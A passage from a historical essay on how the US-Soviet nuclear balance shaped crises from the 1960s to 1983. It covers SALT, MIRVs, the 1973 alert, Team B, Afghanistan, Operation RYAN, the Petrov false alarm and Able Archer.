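The best reply to Preble and Ruiz is that Khrushchev himself thought the balance mattered. If a few dozen ICBMs gave him all the deterrence he needed, and extra missiles brought no influence, it is hard to see why he took such a risk to add forty launchers. Preble and Ruiz could answer that he was wrong, or that he was mainly protecting Cuba. They also cite an objection from the political scientist Todd Sechser that if everyone knows who is stronger, and the weaker side always yields, crises should not happen. Khrushchev started this one when the Soviet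 Union was behind by twelve to one. But he hoped to have the missiles working before the Americans learned of them, so he may have expected to avoid the standoff that he lost.

Berlin helps to separate the effect of nuclear superiority from that of conventional strength. Soviet forces could have taken West Berlin as easily as American forces could have blockaded Cuba, so conventional strength alone cannot explain why Khrushchev did not seize the city. He evidently feared that a war would spread. He could have feared this even if the Soviet Union had not been behind in nuclear weapons, though being behind must have made the fear worse. American nuclear superiority probably contributed to the Soviet retreat from Cuba, but the documents do not show that it was decisive, and the United States still had to make concessions.

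### Who prevailed, and how dangerous it was

The United States got more of what it wanted. The Soviet missiles left Cuba publicly, under American observation, while the American Jupiter missiles left Turkey quietly, months later, after Polaris submarines had made them unnecessary. Khrushchev's colleagues held the humiliation against him when they removed him from power in 1964. But Khrushchev did save the Cuban government, which outlasted the Soviet Union. As Krepon points out, the American win was conditional on removing the missiles from Turkey and leaving Castro in place.

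We can't tell from any of this how likely a war was. Kennedy reportedly put the chance between one in three and even. Bundy later thought it had been no more than about one in a hundred, because both leaders were determined to avoid a war. They did become more cautious as the crisis went on, which supports his reasoning, but his figure seems too low once we include the B-59, the two U-2s, and an invasion force that did not know it would face nuclear weapons.

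The American lead both reduced and increased the danger. It probably made Khrushchev quicker to give up, which shortened the most dangerous part of the crisis. But it had also given him a reason to send the missiles. The Soviet submarine commanders reported afterward that American anti-submarine forces were a hundred times stronger than their own, and this strength allowed the Americans to harass Savitsky until he thought he was at war.

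Norris thinks it was lucky that both arsenals were immature. Most Soviet missiles took hours to prepare for launch, and the two sides' warning and alert systems did not yet react to each other within minutes, as they would once the Soviet Union caught up. A similar crisis at parity might have escalated faster. But soon after the crisis, the Soviet diplomat Vasily Kuznetsov told an American negotiator, John McCloy, that the United States would never be able to do this to the Soviet Union again, and over the next decade the Soviet Union built more than a thousand ICBMs.

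## 1969 to 1979: the Soviet Union drew level and seemed to be gaining

The Soviet Union had 42 ICBMs during the Cuban missile crisis and more than 1,250 modern ones in 1970, while the United States had stopped at 1,054. Each country could now destroy the other even after suffering a first strike, and in 1972 their leaders signed the first agreements to limit long-range nuclear weapons. But by the end of 1979, Soviet troops were in Afghanistan, many American officials believed the Soviet Union was pulling ahead, and many senior Soviet officers believed the United States was preparing a first strike.

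### Equal numbers, unequal missiles

While the Soviet Union was far behind, it had little reason to sign an agreement that would keep it there, and the United States had little reason to give up its lead. Parity removed both objections. In May 1972, after the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev, who had replaced Khrushchev in 1964, signed two agreements in Moscow.

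The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed each side only two small sites, later one, for shooting down incoming missiles. This kept both countries exposed to retaliation. Otherwise, a government that could block a weakened counterattack might be tempted to strike first. The other agreement froze missile launchers for five years, with limits of 1,618 ICBM launchers for the Soviet Union and 1,054 for the United States. The Americans accepted the lower number partly because they had more bombers and the agreement did not limit warheads.

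In 1970 the United States began deploying MIRVs, sets of warheads that ride on one missile but can each hit a different target. Neither the American nor the Soviet armed forces wanted to give them up. Charles Glaser, a reviewer in Talmadge, Cunningham and colleagues' *H-Diplo Roundtable XXIII-11* (2021), quotes the chief American negotiator, Gerard Smith, who thought this shared interest had done much to spoil the chances of a ban.

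MIRVs made equal numbers of missiles much less reassuring. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles in silos, and an attacker needs two warheads to be fairly sure of destroying a silo. If each missile carries one warhead, the attacker uses all its missiles to destroy half of the other side's. If each carries ten, it can attack all 1,000 silos with 200 missiles and keep 800 in reserve.

Soviet missiles were larger than American ones, so they could carry more warheads. Podvig (2008), in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, reports that American ICBMs carried about 2,200 warheads by the mid-1970s. The Soviet Union deployed its first missile with MIRVs in 1974 and was soon adding about 500 ICBM warheads a year. By 1979 it had almost 500 such missiles, with more than 3,000 warheads. The United States still had more long-range warheads in total because of its submarines and bombers, but the Soviet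 lead in ICBM warheads was new and growing.

SALT II, which Brezhnev and Jimmy Carter signed in June 1979, limited the number of missiles with MIRVs, but at a high level. In *The Revolution that Failed* (2020), the political scientist Brendan Rittenhouse Green concludes that a decade of talks produced little more than caps at very high numbers, with the possible exception of the missile-defense treaty. Parity also worried some American allies. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Soviet Theater Nuclear Forces* describes a 1977 speech in which the West German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, said that SALT had neutralized the superpowers' long-range weapons. If he was right, the Soviet advantage in other forces in Europe mattered more.

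### The alert of October 1973

On October 6, 1973, Egypt and Syria attacked Israel with Soviet weapons. Israel had American weapons. By October 24, Israeli forces had surrounded an Egyptian army despite a ceasefire. Brezhnev wrote to Nixon proposing that Soviet and American troops enforce the ceasefire together. He added that if the United States refused, the Soviet Union might have to consider acting alone. American intelligence already knew that Soviet airborne divisions were on alert.

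Henry Kissinger, then both secretary of state and national security adviser, met a few senior officials at the White House late that evening. Nixon was asleep, and his chief of staff did not wake him. Shortly before midnight the group put American forces around the world on DEFCON 3, as Kennedy had done during his speech about Cuba.

The Politburo, the committee that ran the Soviet Union, met the next day. Victor Israelyan, a Soviet diplomat who was present, later recalled that the alert puzzled the members. Some wanted to mobilize troops, but Brezhnev preferred to do nothing. Egypt withdrew its request for a superpower force and accepted United Nations troops instead, and the alert soon ended.

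The boldness hypothesis explains this crisis poorly. Brezhnev made his threat because an ally was losing a war, and he dropped it once the ally was safe. Kissinger suspected that Soviet leaders were trying to exploit Nixon's weakness during the Watergate scandal, but Israelyan's account gives little support for this.

In 1973 the United States had no usable nuclear superiority, yet the Soviet Union did not send troops. This is only weak evidence against the view of some scholars that success in a crisis requires nuclear superiority, because Brezhnev may never have intended to send troops. The greatest danger was probably in the Mediterranean, where Soviet ships followed American aircraft carriers at close range and each side would have gained a great deal by firing first.

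### Vietnam, Angola and Ethiopia

Soviet leaders saw parity as part of a broader shift in the correlation of forces. In 1971 the foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, told a Communist Party congress that nobody could now settle any important international question without the Soviet Union. Over the next four years an oil crisis damaged the western economies, a right-wing dictatorship fell in Portugal, and the United States lost in Vietnam. Soviet writers argued that growing socialist strength had forced the Americans into détente, the easing of tension in the early 1970s. On this view, détente gave the Soviet Union no reason to stop helping revolutions, as Brezhnev told the next party congress in February 1976.

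By then, Soviet-armed Cuban troops were winning a war in Angola. Three movements had fought over the country as Portugal prepared to leave it in 1975. The Soviet Union and Cuba supported one, and the United States and South Africa supported its rivals. In December 1975 the US Senate voted to cut off money for the American operation. In 1977 Somalia invaded Ethiopia, and the Soviet Union sent Ethiopia advisers and about a billion dollars' worth of weapons. The Ethiopians and more than 10,000 Cuban soldiers had driven the Somalis out by March 1978.

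The sequence of events is the best evidence that confidence encouraged these interventions. Congress had refused to save South Vietnam in the spring of 1975 and then to fight for Angola, so Soviet leaders had good reason to expect little resistance in Ethiopia. The operation there was also much larger and more directly Soviet than the one in Angola. American officials drew the same connection. Podvig quotes Donald Rumsfeld, then secretary of defense, warning of a "fundamental shift in the 'correlation of forces'" that would give the Soviets leverage in a crisis.

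But Fidel Castro appears to have sent the first combat troops to Angola on his own initiative. Brezhnev had reportedly refused to transport Cuban soldiers a few months earlier, and Soviet aircraft began carrying them only in January 1976, after the Senate vote. The Soviet advance in Ethiopia was hardly planned, because Somalia had been a Soviet ally and the Soviet Union lost its naval base there by changing sides. Confidence probably made Soviet leaders more willing to use opportunities that others had created. They did so where American forces were absent, so the wars harmed détente and the people living there far more than they raised the risk of nuclear war.

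### Team B and the window of vulnerability

The Soviet build-up was real, but American officials disagreed about its purpose. Soviet leaders kept their nuclear strategy secret, so outsiders had to rely on indirect clues. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Deterring Nuclear War 2; The Soviet View*, both hawks and doves could find plenty of quotations and statistics to support their readings.

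In 1976 the CIA let a group of outside experts, known as Team B, reexamine its classified evidence. The historian Richard Pipes led the panel on Soviet aims, and its members included Paul Nitze, who had drafted NSC 68 and much of the Gaither report. The panel concluded that the Soviet Union wanted the ability to win a nuclear war. An official estimate soon afterward described the Soviet goal as the ability to "fight, survive, and win a nuclear war". In November 1976 Nitze and other prominent Democrats and Republicans launched the Committee on the Present Danger, which campaigned for higher military spending and later against SALT II.

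According to Njolstad, one American camp had accepted parity for about a decade after the Cuban crisis, but another camp, which wanted superiority, regained influence from the mid-1970s. He attributes this to a conservative turn in American society, growing worry about Soviet forces, and new technology for missile defense and for controlling forces during a war.

The worry centered on what *America's Cold Warrior*, a biography of Nitze, calls the "Nitze Scenario":

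1. Soviet missiles destroy the American ICBMs but leave the cities intact.
2. The president still has missiles on submarines, but these are suited to attacking cities and not accurate enough to destroy missile silos.
3. If the president orders an attack on Soviet cities, the Soviet Union uses the missiles it kept in reserve to destroy American cities.
4. The president therefore gives in.

Nitze and his allies feared that American leaders who knew this was possible would back down in crises, even if the Soviets never carried it out. They called the years until new American missiles could enter service, in the mid to late 1980s, a "window of vulnerability".

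According to one common calculation, the Soviet Union could destroy about 90 percent of American ICBMs with only 210 of its 1,400. The United States had 1,054 silos, and two warheads for each comes to 2,108, which is almost exactly what 210 missiles with ten warheads each would carry. Whether two warheads were enough depended on their accuracy, which engineers measure by the radius within which half of them land. Suppose that a warhead destroys a silo if it lands within 300 meters. If the radius is r meters, one warhead succeeds with probability

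1 − 0.5^((300/r)²).

The table applies this simplified formula to American estimates and to the Soviet figures that Podvig later found in the papers of Vitalii Kataev, a Communist Party adviser on missile programs.

| Radius within which half the warheads land | Source of the figure | One warhead succeeds | At least one of two succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 m | Soviet records: most early missiles with MIRVs | 12% | 22% |
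| 470 m | American estimate of the early missiles, 1974 | 25% | 43% |
| 400 m | Soviet tests of improved missiles | 32% | 54% |
| 280 m | American estimate of the improved missiles, low end | 55% | 80% |
| 220 m | American estimate of the improved missiles, high end | 72% | 92% |

The American estimates produce a result close to the official 1981 figure of 75 to 80 percent of silos destroyed, rising to about 90 percent by the mid-1980s. With the accuracy that the Soviets measured in their own tests, nearly half the silos survive, and slightly more than half if one warhead in five fails. The Soviet Union did not deploy missiles accurate to 220 meters until 1988. Podvig calculates that it took until 1991 to barely reach the capability that American intelligence had reported a decade earlier.

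Even if the American estimates had been right, the Nitze Scenario required a Soviet leader to gamble on an attack that nobody had practiced at full scale. The fallout alone would probably have killed millions of Americans, and the president would still have had thousands of warheads. *Politically unthinkable* (Michaels, 2024) argues that technical criticism of such scenarios has limits, and that planners should also consider how politically difficult it would be to decide to use nuclear weapons at all. In 1983 a presidential commission reported that a disarming Soviet attack was virtually impossible.

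Still, the alarm had a better basis than the missile gap, because this time the missiles existed. The analysts could not see Kataev's papers, and they had little reason to trust Soviet assurances that the program was defensive while its details were secret. Podvig does not consider the program benign either, but he thinks the momentum of the Soviet arms industry drove it much more than any plan for a first strike.

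### What Soviet officers feared

At an exercise in 1972, officers told Soviet leaders that an American attack would kill 80 million people and destroy 85 percent of the country's industry. They then asked Brezhnev to press a button to launch practice missiles. A general who was there recalled that Brezhnev trembled and asked the defense minister whether this was "definitely an exercise".

As the Cold War ended, a Pentagon contractor collected interviews with former Soviet officials. Burr and Savranskaya (2009), in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials*, report that virtually all of the officials had believed the United States was preparing a first strike. Soviet officers had seen in satellite photographs that American missile silos were fairly close together and had relatively thin covers. They reasoned that a country would leave its missiles so exposed only if it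 meant to fire them first. The same vulnerability alarmed Nitze because he feared the Soviet Union could destroy the silos in a first strike.

People interviewed years later may remember their intentions as more peaceful than they were, but the documents support their accounts on several points. American intelligence estimated in 1978 that about 650 Soviet ICBMs would survive an American first strike. Podvig estimates that the true number was about 300 and would fall as American missiles improved. The Soviet Union put much of its effort into stronger silos, radiation-resistant electronics, and mobile missiles, which are most useful to a country that expects to be attacked.

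Soviet missile submarines were also vulnerable. To come within range of the United States, the older ones had to pass between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, where the US Navy listened for them with microphones on the seabed. *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (Long and Green, 2015) describes how American submarines then followed them, sometimes for an entire patrol. In 1970 alone, American submarines collided at least three times with Soviet ones they were following. Later Soviet submarines were harder to track because their missiles could reach the United States from waters near home. Long and Green take no position on whether an American first strike would have worked in any given year.

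In *The Revolution that Failed*, Green argues that American leaders did not treat parity as permanent. They used arms control to limit missile numbers, where the Soviets did well, and competed in accuracy, submarine tracking and other technology, where the United States was ahead. Milne (2017), in *Hope Springs Eternal*, similarly finds that neither the United States nor the Soviet Union ever settled on the view that mutual vulnerability would last.

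Talmadge and colleagues disagree about Green's argument. Marc Trachtenberg finds it convincing. Glaser accepts that the Soviets had reason to worry about their submarines, and points to a 2017 article in which Green and Long examine Soviet fears at greater length. But he notes that the submarines were most vulnerable when Soviet ICBMs were still fairly safe, so the Soviet Union could always have retaliated. He also finds little evidence that American officials calculated how many Soviet weapons would survive an attack, which they would have needed to do if they seriously hoped to escape retaliation. Fiona Cunningham adds that American officials never explained how a better arsenal would help in a crisis if the Soviets could still destroy several American cities.

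Green agrees that neither side escaped the stalemate. His evidence is strongest on a narrower point, that American officials kept looking for an advantage after parity had supposedly made one useless. Their search frightened Soviet officers, whether or not the advantage was real. It also made a crisis more dangerous, because the interviews suggest that the Soviet Union kept the option of a preemptive attack during the 1970s, while American officials were coming to think one unlikely. Kissinger's 1973 alert was therefore riskier than it probably seemed in Washington.

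### Afghanistan

Afghan communists seized power in April 1978 and soon faced revolts across the country. In March 1979 rebels and mutinous soldiers took the city of Herat, and the Afghan leader, Nur Muhammad Taraki, asked for Soviet troops. According to the minutes of the Politburo's discussions from March 17 to 19, Gromyko said on the first day that "under no circumstances" could the Soviet Union lose Afghanistan. By the second day he and most of his colleagues opposed sending troops. Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, said they could save the revolution only with Soviet bayonets, and that this was unacceptable. Gromyko warned that an invasion would undo years of work on détente and arms control and would be a gift to China, and the Politburo refused Taraki's request.

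The Politburo did not send an invasion force into Afghanistan until its position there had become much worse. If confidence in the correlation of forces had been driving Soviet policy, March 1979 would have been a good time to intervene, since a friendly government was asking for help. That autumn Taraki's deputy, Hafizullah Amin, overthrew him and had him killed. In early December Andropov wrote to Brezhnev that Amin might be turning toward the West and that the gains of the revolution were in danger. On December 12 the Politburo approved the invasion in a short handwritten resolution that referred to the country only as "A". Soviet troops crossed the border in force on December 25 and killed Amin two days later.

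The December resolution gives no reasons, so there is less evidence about the motives for the final decision than for the refusal in March. But Andropov's letter and the leadership's later explanations both suggest that Soviet leaders feared losing a client state on their border, possibly to the United States. They also had less to lose by then, because détente was already failing. SALT II was in trouble in the Senate, and NATO decided to deploy new missiles in Europe on the same day that the Politburo approved the invasion. Soviet leaders were also somewhat overconfident, since they expected a short operation and overruled generals who doubted it. But the invasion was mainly a gamble to avoid a loss, as prospect theory predicts, and documents from before the invasion support that reading.

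Many American officials saw the invasion of Afghanistan as a confident advance toward the oil of the Persian Gulf. Carter asked the Senate to postpone its vote on SALT II, and in January 1980 he announced that the United States would use force if necessary to keep any outside power from controlling the Gulf. The Soviet Union had invaded to hold on to a failing ally, and the Politburo had apparently not planned to attack the Gulf, but the invasion led the United States to threaten war over the region.

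### Was the decade safer?

The 1970s were probably safer than the 1960s. The only confrontation that led to a worldwide American alert was over within days, and nothing in the decade was as dangerous as the Cuban missile crisis. But much of the improvement had little to do with parity. In 1971 the four powers that occupied Berlin agreed on access to the city, which reduced tension in the place where a war had been most likely to start. The missile crisis had also frightened the American and Soviet governments into setting up a direct communications link, and in 1972 they agreed on rules to prevent incidents between their ships.

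Parity removed one important danger. Khrushchev had put missiles in Cuba partly because he was so far behind, and Brezhnev had no such reason to gamble. Disarming the Soviet Union with a few dozen bombers, as Kaysen had proposed in 1961, was also much harder to imagine. But a crisis on the scale of Cuba would have been more dangerous in 1979 than in 1962. Both sides had many more warheads ready to fire, Soviet commanders were relying more on launching their missiles at the first warning of an attack, and American warning systems were about to produce serious false alarms.

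Relations were best in the early 1970s, when both governments publicly accepted rough equality. Relations worsened as each side came to suspect the other of seeking an advantage. This fits the disputed-balance hypothesis better than the idea that equality is safe in itself. The 1973 alert happened during those better years, so agreement about the balance did not prevent crises. That agreement may have made the 1973 crisis easier to end, because Brezhnev could ignore the alert without appearing to give way to a stronger opponent.

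## 1983: the Soviet Union was losing ground and feared attack

By the early 1980s each superpower believed the other was pulling ahead. In 1982 President Ronald Reagan said that the Soviet Union had "a definite margin of superiority", and many American officials still worried about the window of vulnerability. The Soviet Union did have more nuclear warheads in total. But its leaders saw a stagnant economy, an American military build-up, and new American missiles due in Europe by the end of 1983, and concluded that they were losing ground.

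Historians agree on that, but not on whether Soviet leaders also expected an American attack in November 1983, when NATO practiced firing its nuclear weapons.

### Eight minutes' warning

*The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, is the fullest American account of Soviet fears. The US government released most of it in 2015. The Board found that advisers had persuaded Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, that the Soviet Union would keep falling behind in economic power and science. Vladimir Kryuchkov, who ran the KGB's foreign intelligence, told officers in February 1981 that bad harvests, bad planning and a lack of discipline had left the economy in a poor state.

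Meanwhile, the United States was developing the MX ICBM and the submarine-launched Trident D-5, which Soviet analysts thought would be accurate enough to destroy missile silos and command posts. This worried them because much of the Soviet arsenal could not survive a surprise attack. The Soviet Union kept no bombers ready for immediate takeoff, and only 15 to 18 percent of its missile submarines were normally at sea. About 95 percent of its silo-based missiles could be launched within minutes, but only if the leadership gave the order before American warheads arrived.

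New radars and satellites had just given Soviet leaders more time to respond to an attack, about 30 minutes for American ICBMs and a little over 15 for submarine missiles. In late 1983, NATO was due to begin deploying nearly 600 Pershing II and cruise missiles in western Europe, in answer to the Soviet SS-20, a missile aimed at the same region. Soviet planners calculated that the Pershing II would cut their warning of an attack on Moscow to about eight minutes. They believed it could fly 2,500 kilometers. Its actual range was 1,800 kilometers, too short to reach Moscow from West Germany, but they had little reason to trust American assurances about its range.

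Andropov would have had to decide in those few minutes. He became Soviet leader when Brezhnev died in November 1982, and by late September 1983 his kidneys had failed.

On March 23, 1983, Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a research program on shooting down incoming missiles. He hoped it would make nuclear weapons useless, and guessed in his diary that it might take twenty years or more. Andropov replied in the newspaper Pravda that the plan might look attractive to a layman, but that the United States was still building up its offensive forces to gain a first-strike capability. The shield did not yet exist, but Soviet officials feared, as the negotiators of the 1972 missile-defense treaty had, that even a partial one could make a first strike tempting.

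### Operation RYAN

In May 1981 Andropov told a KGB conference that the new American administration was preparing for war and that a nuclear first strike was possible. He made detecting such a strike the KGB's top priority. The effort became known as RYAN, from the Russian words for "nuclear missile attack", or VRYAN, which adds the word for "surprise".

Two months later Andropov sounded less alarmed. He told Erich Mielke, the head of the East German secret police, that the Americans were preparing for war but not willing to start one. He said they wanted superiority to "declare checkmate against us without starting a war". The historian Simon Miles quotes this conversation in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), the most detailed argument that the danger has been exaggerated. Andropov was describing compellence, and he may have feared American blackmail more than an American attack. He may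 have warned KGB officers of an attack to make them work harder.

The KGB's instructions were bound to produce alarming reports. In February 1983 the KGB told its offices in NATO countries to report on RYAN every two weeks, even if they had learned nothing new. Moscow assumed NATO would attack seven to ten days after making a preliminary decision, so officers had to look for preparations a government might make in that time. Over the next two years the list of signs grew to include blood drives, unusually full parking lots at government buildings, the mass slaughter of livestock, movements of gold and valuable paintings, and the arrival of several former presidents in Washington.

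None of the London officers who worked on these reports believed an attack was coming, according to the Advisory Board. They sent in whatever they could find anyway, usually without naming a source. In March 1984 Moscow praised the London office for a report about a local campaign for blood donors. That month the office sent a British newspaper story about a cruise missile exercise as a top-priority cable "of strategic importance". Readers in Moscow could easily have mistaken such items for secret intelligence that confirmed their fears. Those fears then led them to ask for more reports.

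### A score against a fixed 100

The KGB also had a computer model, developed in the 1970s, that measured the correlation of forces with the United States. Analysts assumed that the United States might be tempted to attack if it ever gained decisive overall superiority, so a low enough Soviet score would serve as a warning. About 200 employees fed in military, economic and political data, chosen from the factors that Soviet experts thought had decided the Second World War. The Politburo reportedly received the results every month.

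The model expressed Soviet power as a percentage of the combined power of the United States. The thresholds below come from the Advisory Board.

| Soviet score (United States = 100) | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 70 | A desirable margin of safety |
| 60 | Safe against an American first strike |
| 45 | The Soviet Union's calculated position by 1984 |
| 40 | Critical; below this, dangerously inferior |

If the score fell below 40, the KGB and the military were to tell the political leaders that they could no longer guarantee the country's security. Censors have blacked out part of the next sentence, but the legible part refers to a preemptive Soviet attack within a few weeks of the score falling that low. The Board found no evidence that the Politburo had based any plans on the score, and could not tell how much Politburo members relied on it. Most of those members had trained as engineers, which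 may have made a number seem more convincing to them.

The KGB's computer model assumed that the United States would attack if it became sufficiently superior, which is in effect the boldness hypothesis. If the censored sentence means what it appears to, Soviet officials expected that they themselves would act as the decline hypothesis predicts.

The score was a poor measure of whether the Soviet Union was safe. The American score was fixed at 100, so the Soviet score could fall even while Soviet strength was growing. For example, if Soviet power rose by 10 percent from a score of 60 while American power rose by 25 percent, the Soviet score would fall to about 53. The score also did not measure how many Soviet weapons would survive an attack. The Board estimated that after a surprise American attack, the Soviet Union could still have delivered about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads that its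 war plans required. That is roughly 1,500 warheads, five times as many as it had ready to use against the United States in 1962, when Kennedy was already unwilling to risk retaliation.

### The airliner and the false alarm

On September 1, 1983, a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines Flight 007, which had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people aboard. Kryuchkov told Mielke later that month that Soviet officials had been certain the plane was spying and would not have fired if they had known it carried passengers. Reagan denounced the attack as a massacre. According to press reports, Soviet officials suspected the Americans of arranging the incident to ensure that the new missiles went to Europe. At the end of the month, Andropov wrote that recent events had dispelled any illusion that American policy might improve.

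In the early hours of September 26, a new Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched missiles, first one and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had at most 25 minutes before they would land. He decided that the alarm was false, partly because a real first strike would have involved far more than five missiles. Investigators later concluded that the satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for missile launches.

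Accounts differ on what Petrov told his superiors. The Conversation's *How the world reached the brink of nuclear war* credits him with preventing a panicked retaliation by breaking the rules and not telling them. Miles reports that Petrov did tell them, and that the General Staff in Moscow accepted his judgment at once. Miles argues that officers who lived in fear of a surprise attack would have been much slower to dismiss a warning of one.

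Petrov's response is good evidence that the fear had not spread through the whole chain of command. But he had reasons to doubt this warning, since the system was new and the reported attack was implausibly small. A false alarm showing hundreds of missiles would have been a harder test, and so would the same alarm in early November, when some Soviet units were on alert.

### Able Archer

NATO held an exercise called Able Archer every autumn to practice the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. In 1983 it ran from November 7 to 11. Some accounts wrongly say it began on November 2. Nate Jones of the National Security Archive, a research group in Washington, corrected the date in Unredacted's *War Scare* (2017).

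In the exercise's script, fighting between Soviet and American clients in the Middle East had grown into a Soviet invasion of Yugoslavia, Finland and Norway. Soviet forces then attacked West Germany with chemical weapons, and NATO answered with a few nuclear strikes. When these failed to stop the invasion, NATO commanders simulated a larger round of strikes on the morning of November 11, and the exercise ended. Unredacted's *The Able Archer 83 War Scare* (2013) recounts this from an American after-action report.

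Able Archer was mostly an exchange of messages between headquarters, but it followed weeks of maneuvers in which thousands of troops arrived from the United States. NATO used new message formats that year, and its forces moved on paper from normal readiness through each stage of alert, whereas earlier exercises had begun at full alert. The Advisory Board heard that some American aircraft had taxied out of their hangars carrying realistic dummy warheads. Reagan, Vice President George Bush and the Joint Chiefs stayed out of the exercise so that it would look less like a real crisis.

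The Soviet military reacted more strongly than in other years. It flew more than 36 intelligence missions and moved some nuclear weapons to combat units by helicopter. From November 4 to 10 it suspended all other flights, probably to have as many aircraft as possible ready to fight. Some air units in East Germany and Poland went on heightened alert. But American intelligence saw no sign of the large-scale mobilization it would have expected before a Soviet attack on NATO.

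Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US Air Force in Europe, learned of the alert and recommended that American forces not raise their own alert level. He did not know how worried the Soviets might be, and the Advisory Board concluded that he and his colleagues had acted correctly "out of instinct, not informed guidance". In a memorandum written in January 1989, shortly before he retired, Perroots asked what might have happened if he had recommended raising the alert level. Soviet officers who already suspected that the exercise was cover for an attack would then have seen American forces preparing for war.

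### Did Soviet leaders expect an attack?

A danger that came to nothing is hard to judge, as Lewis (2026) notes at the start of *Unfriendly Exchange*, a review of Michael Dobbs's new book on the scare, *The Six Minute War*. American intelligence agencies concluded in 1984 that there had been little danger. They wrote that Soviet leaders did not perceive "a genuine danger of imminent conflict" and were trying to frighten western voters into opposing the new missiles.

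Perroots's memorandum prompted the Advisory Board to look again. Its staff read hundreds of documents and interviewed more than 75 American and British officials. They had "little doubt" that Able Archer had genuinely worried the Soviets, but found it hard to gauge how much. They thought at least some Soviet forces had been preparing to preempt a NATO attack or retaliate against one.

The Board also criticized the agencies for choosing the most likely explanation and explaining away everything that did not fit it. The Board thought they should have given each explanation a probability and then considered how much harm could follow from wrongly rejecting it. Even if Soviet fear had been the least likely explanation, ignoring real fear could have led to war, while ignoring a bluff would have done little harm.

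Nate Jones goes further than the Board. In a 2016 book that the National Security Archive summarizes, he argues that Able Archer risked nuclear war. Paul Dibb, a former Australian intelligence official, is similarly alarmed in The Strategist's *America's greatest intelligence failure?* (2015). Both rely heavily on the Board's review, but other evidence also supports them. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for the British, said that Moscow sent its offices an urgent telegram on November 8 or 9 about an alert at American bases. A Soviet General Staff article from February 1984 complained that NATO's 1983 exercises had been difficult to distinguish from preparations for real aggression.

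Miles thinks that most of this case leads back to Gordievsky, whose telegram no one has found in an archive. He looked instead at Soviet, East German and Czechoslovak records:

- East German officers knew the script in advance, and noted that its nuclear stage reflected the purpose of the exercise and not NATO's view of the world situation.
- Rainer Rupp, an East German spy at NATO headquarters, reported no sign that NATO was preparing for war.
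- The Politburo discussed domestic matters at its first meeting after the exercise, on November 15. It had held an emergency meeting the day after the airliner was shot down.
- A month before Able Archer, Kryuchkov told the East Germans that the central decisions about RYAN had yet to be made. The KGB did not finish its list of 292 warning signs until 1986.

The last item is hard to reconcile with the Board's description of a model whose scores were already going to the Politburo. The Board may be describing an older part of the program, which calculated relative power, and Miles a newer attempt to have computers assess warning signs. If so, Miles's evidence shows that the newer part was not ready in 1983, but we can infer little from it about the older one.

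Miles also cites former Soviet officials who denied there had been a war scare. One of them, Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, said in 1991 that "war was not considered imminent". But the Advisory Board reported that Akhromeyev told colleagues in 1984 that war was imminent, and that he compared the situation to the weeks before the German invasion of 1941. Akhromeyev may have forgotten or changed his story, or the Board's informant may have been wrong. These conflicting accounts are a good reason not to rest the argument on anyone's recollections, including Gordievsky's.

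The date the alert ended bears on whether Soviet commanders feared that the exercise was hiding a real attack. Miles puts it on November 9, just as the exercise's script reached the first use of nuclear weapons. Commanders with that fear would hardly have relaxed then. The Board wrote that the alert had ended "by November 11", which is compatible with Miles's date, but its evidence that flights stayed suspended through November 10 is harder to reconcile with an end on November 9.

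Miles argues again in *The Mythical War Scare of 1983* (2021), written for War on the Rocks after Perroots's memorandum became public, that American sources cannot settle what Soviet leaders believed. He is right, but the evidence for the military alert comes from American intercepts rather than from Gordievsky. The intercepted orders to the Soviet air army in Poland included, according to Perroots, preparations for the immediate use of nuclear weapons. Soviet officials later confirmed that some districts had taken precautions but denied that they had done so out of fear of attack.

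There is strong evidence that Soviet leaders feared the balance was shifting against them, and that some commanders prepared for possible war during Able Archer. The evidence that the Politburo expected an attack that week is weak, and the evidence that it considered launching one is weaker still. The Politburo's silence is not conclusive, because Andropov and the defense minister could have acted without the Politburo in an emergency, but Andropov's guards recalled no urgent visits to his bedside. The main danger was probably the one Perroots described, that each side's precautions would prompt the other to take more. That could have happened even if nobody in the Kremlin had expected war when the exercise began.

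Some records that might settle the question are still secret. The KGB's archives have never been generally open, and Britain has not released its own intelligence report on the episode. The American review has many deletions, including much of its description of what Soviet air units did. The National Security Archive reports that in 2025 the State Department removed 15 pages about Able Archer from its published official history, including Perroots's memorandum, after the CIA won a court case over the original memorandum.

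### Why the fear faded

According to the Advisory Board, the fear lasted about a year after Able Archer. In March and April 1984 the Soviet armed forces held the most comprehensive rehearsal for nuclear war that American intelligence had ever detected. That spring the Politburo also decided not to lend army trucks for the harvest, for the first time since the 1968 invasion of Czechoslovakia.

The fear then faded, although the Soviet Union had not gained any ground. The expected attack had not come. Nikolai Ogarkov, the chief of the General Staff and one of the most pessimistic Soviet commanders, lost his post in the autumn of 1984, and Dmitry Ustinov, the defense minister, died that December. When the KGB's acting chief in London tried to discuss RYAN with a senior friend in Moscow in January 1985, the friend answered with a swear word. If danger had followed the correlation of forces as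 closely as the KGB assumed in its model, Soviet leaders should have been more frightened in 1985 than in 1983. Their beliefs about American intentions evidently mattered at least as much as the correlation of forces.

### Reagan changes his tone

Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" in March 1983. But in a televised speech on January 16, 1984, he called for dialogue and said that the two countries' dislike of each other's systems was no reason to refuse to talk. He imagined a Soviet couple and an American couple sheltering from the rain together and finding they had much in common.

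Able Archer may not have been the only cause of this change. The Week's *The Soviet War Scare of 1983* says that news of the exercise weighed on Reagan's conscience, but lists two other possible influences from the same autumn. Reagan received his first full briefing on the American nuclear war plans, and he watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas. He wrote in his diary on October 10, four weeks before Able Archer, that the film had left him "greatly depressed".

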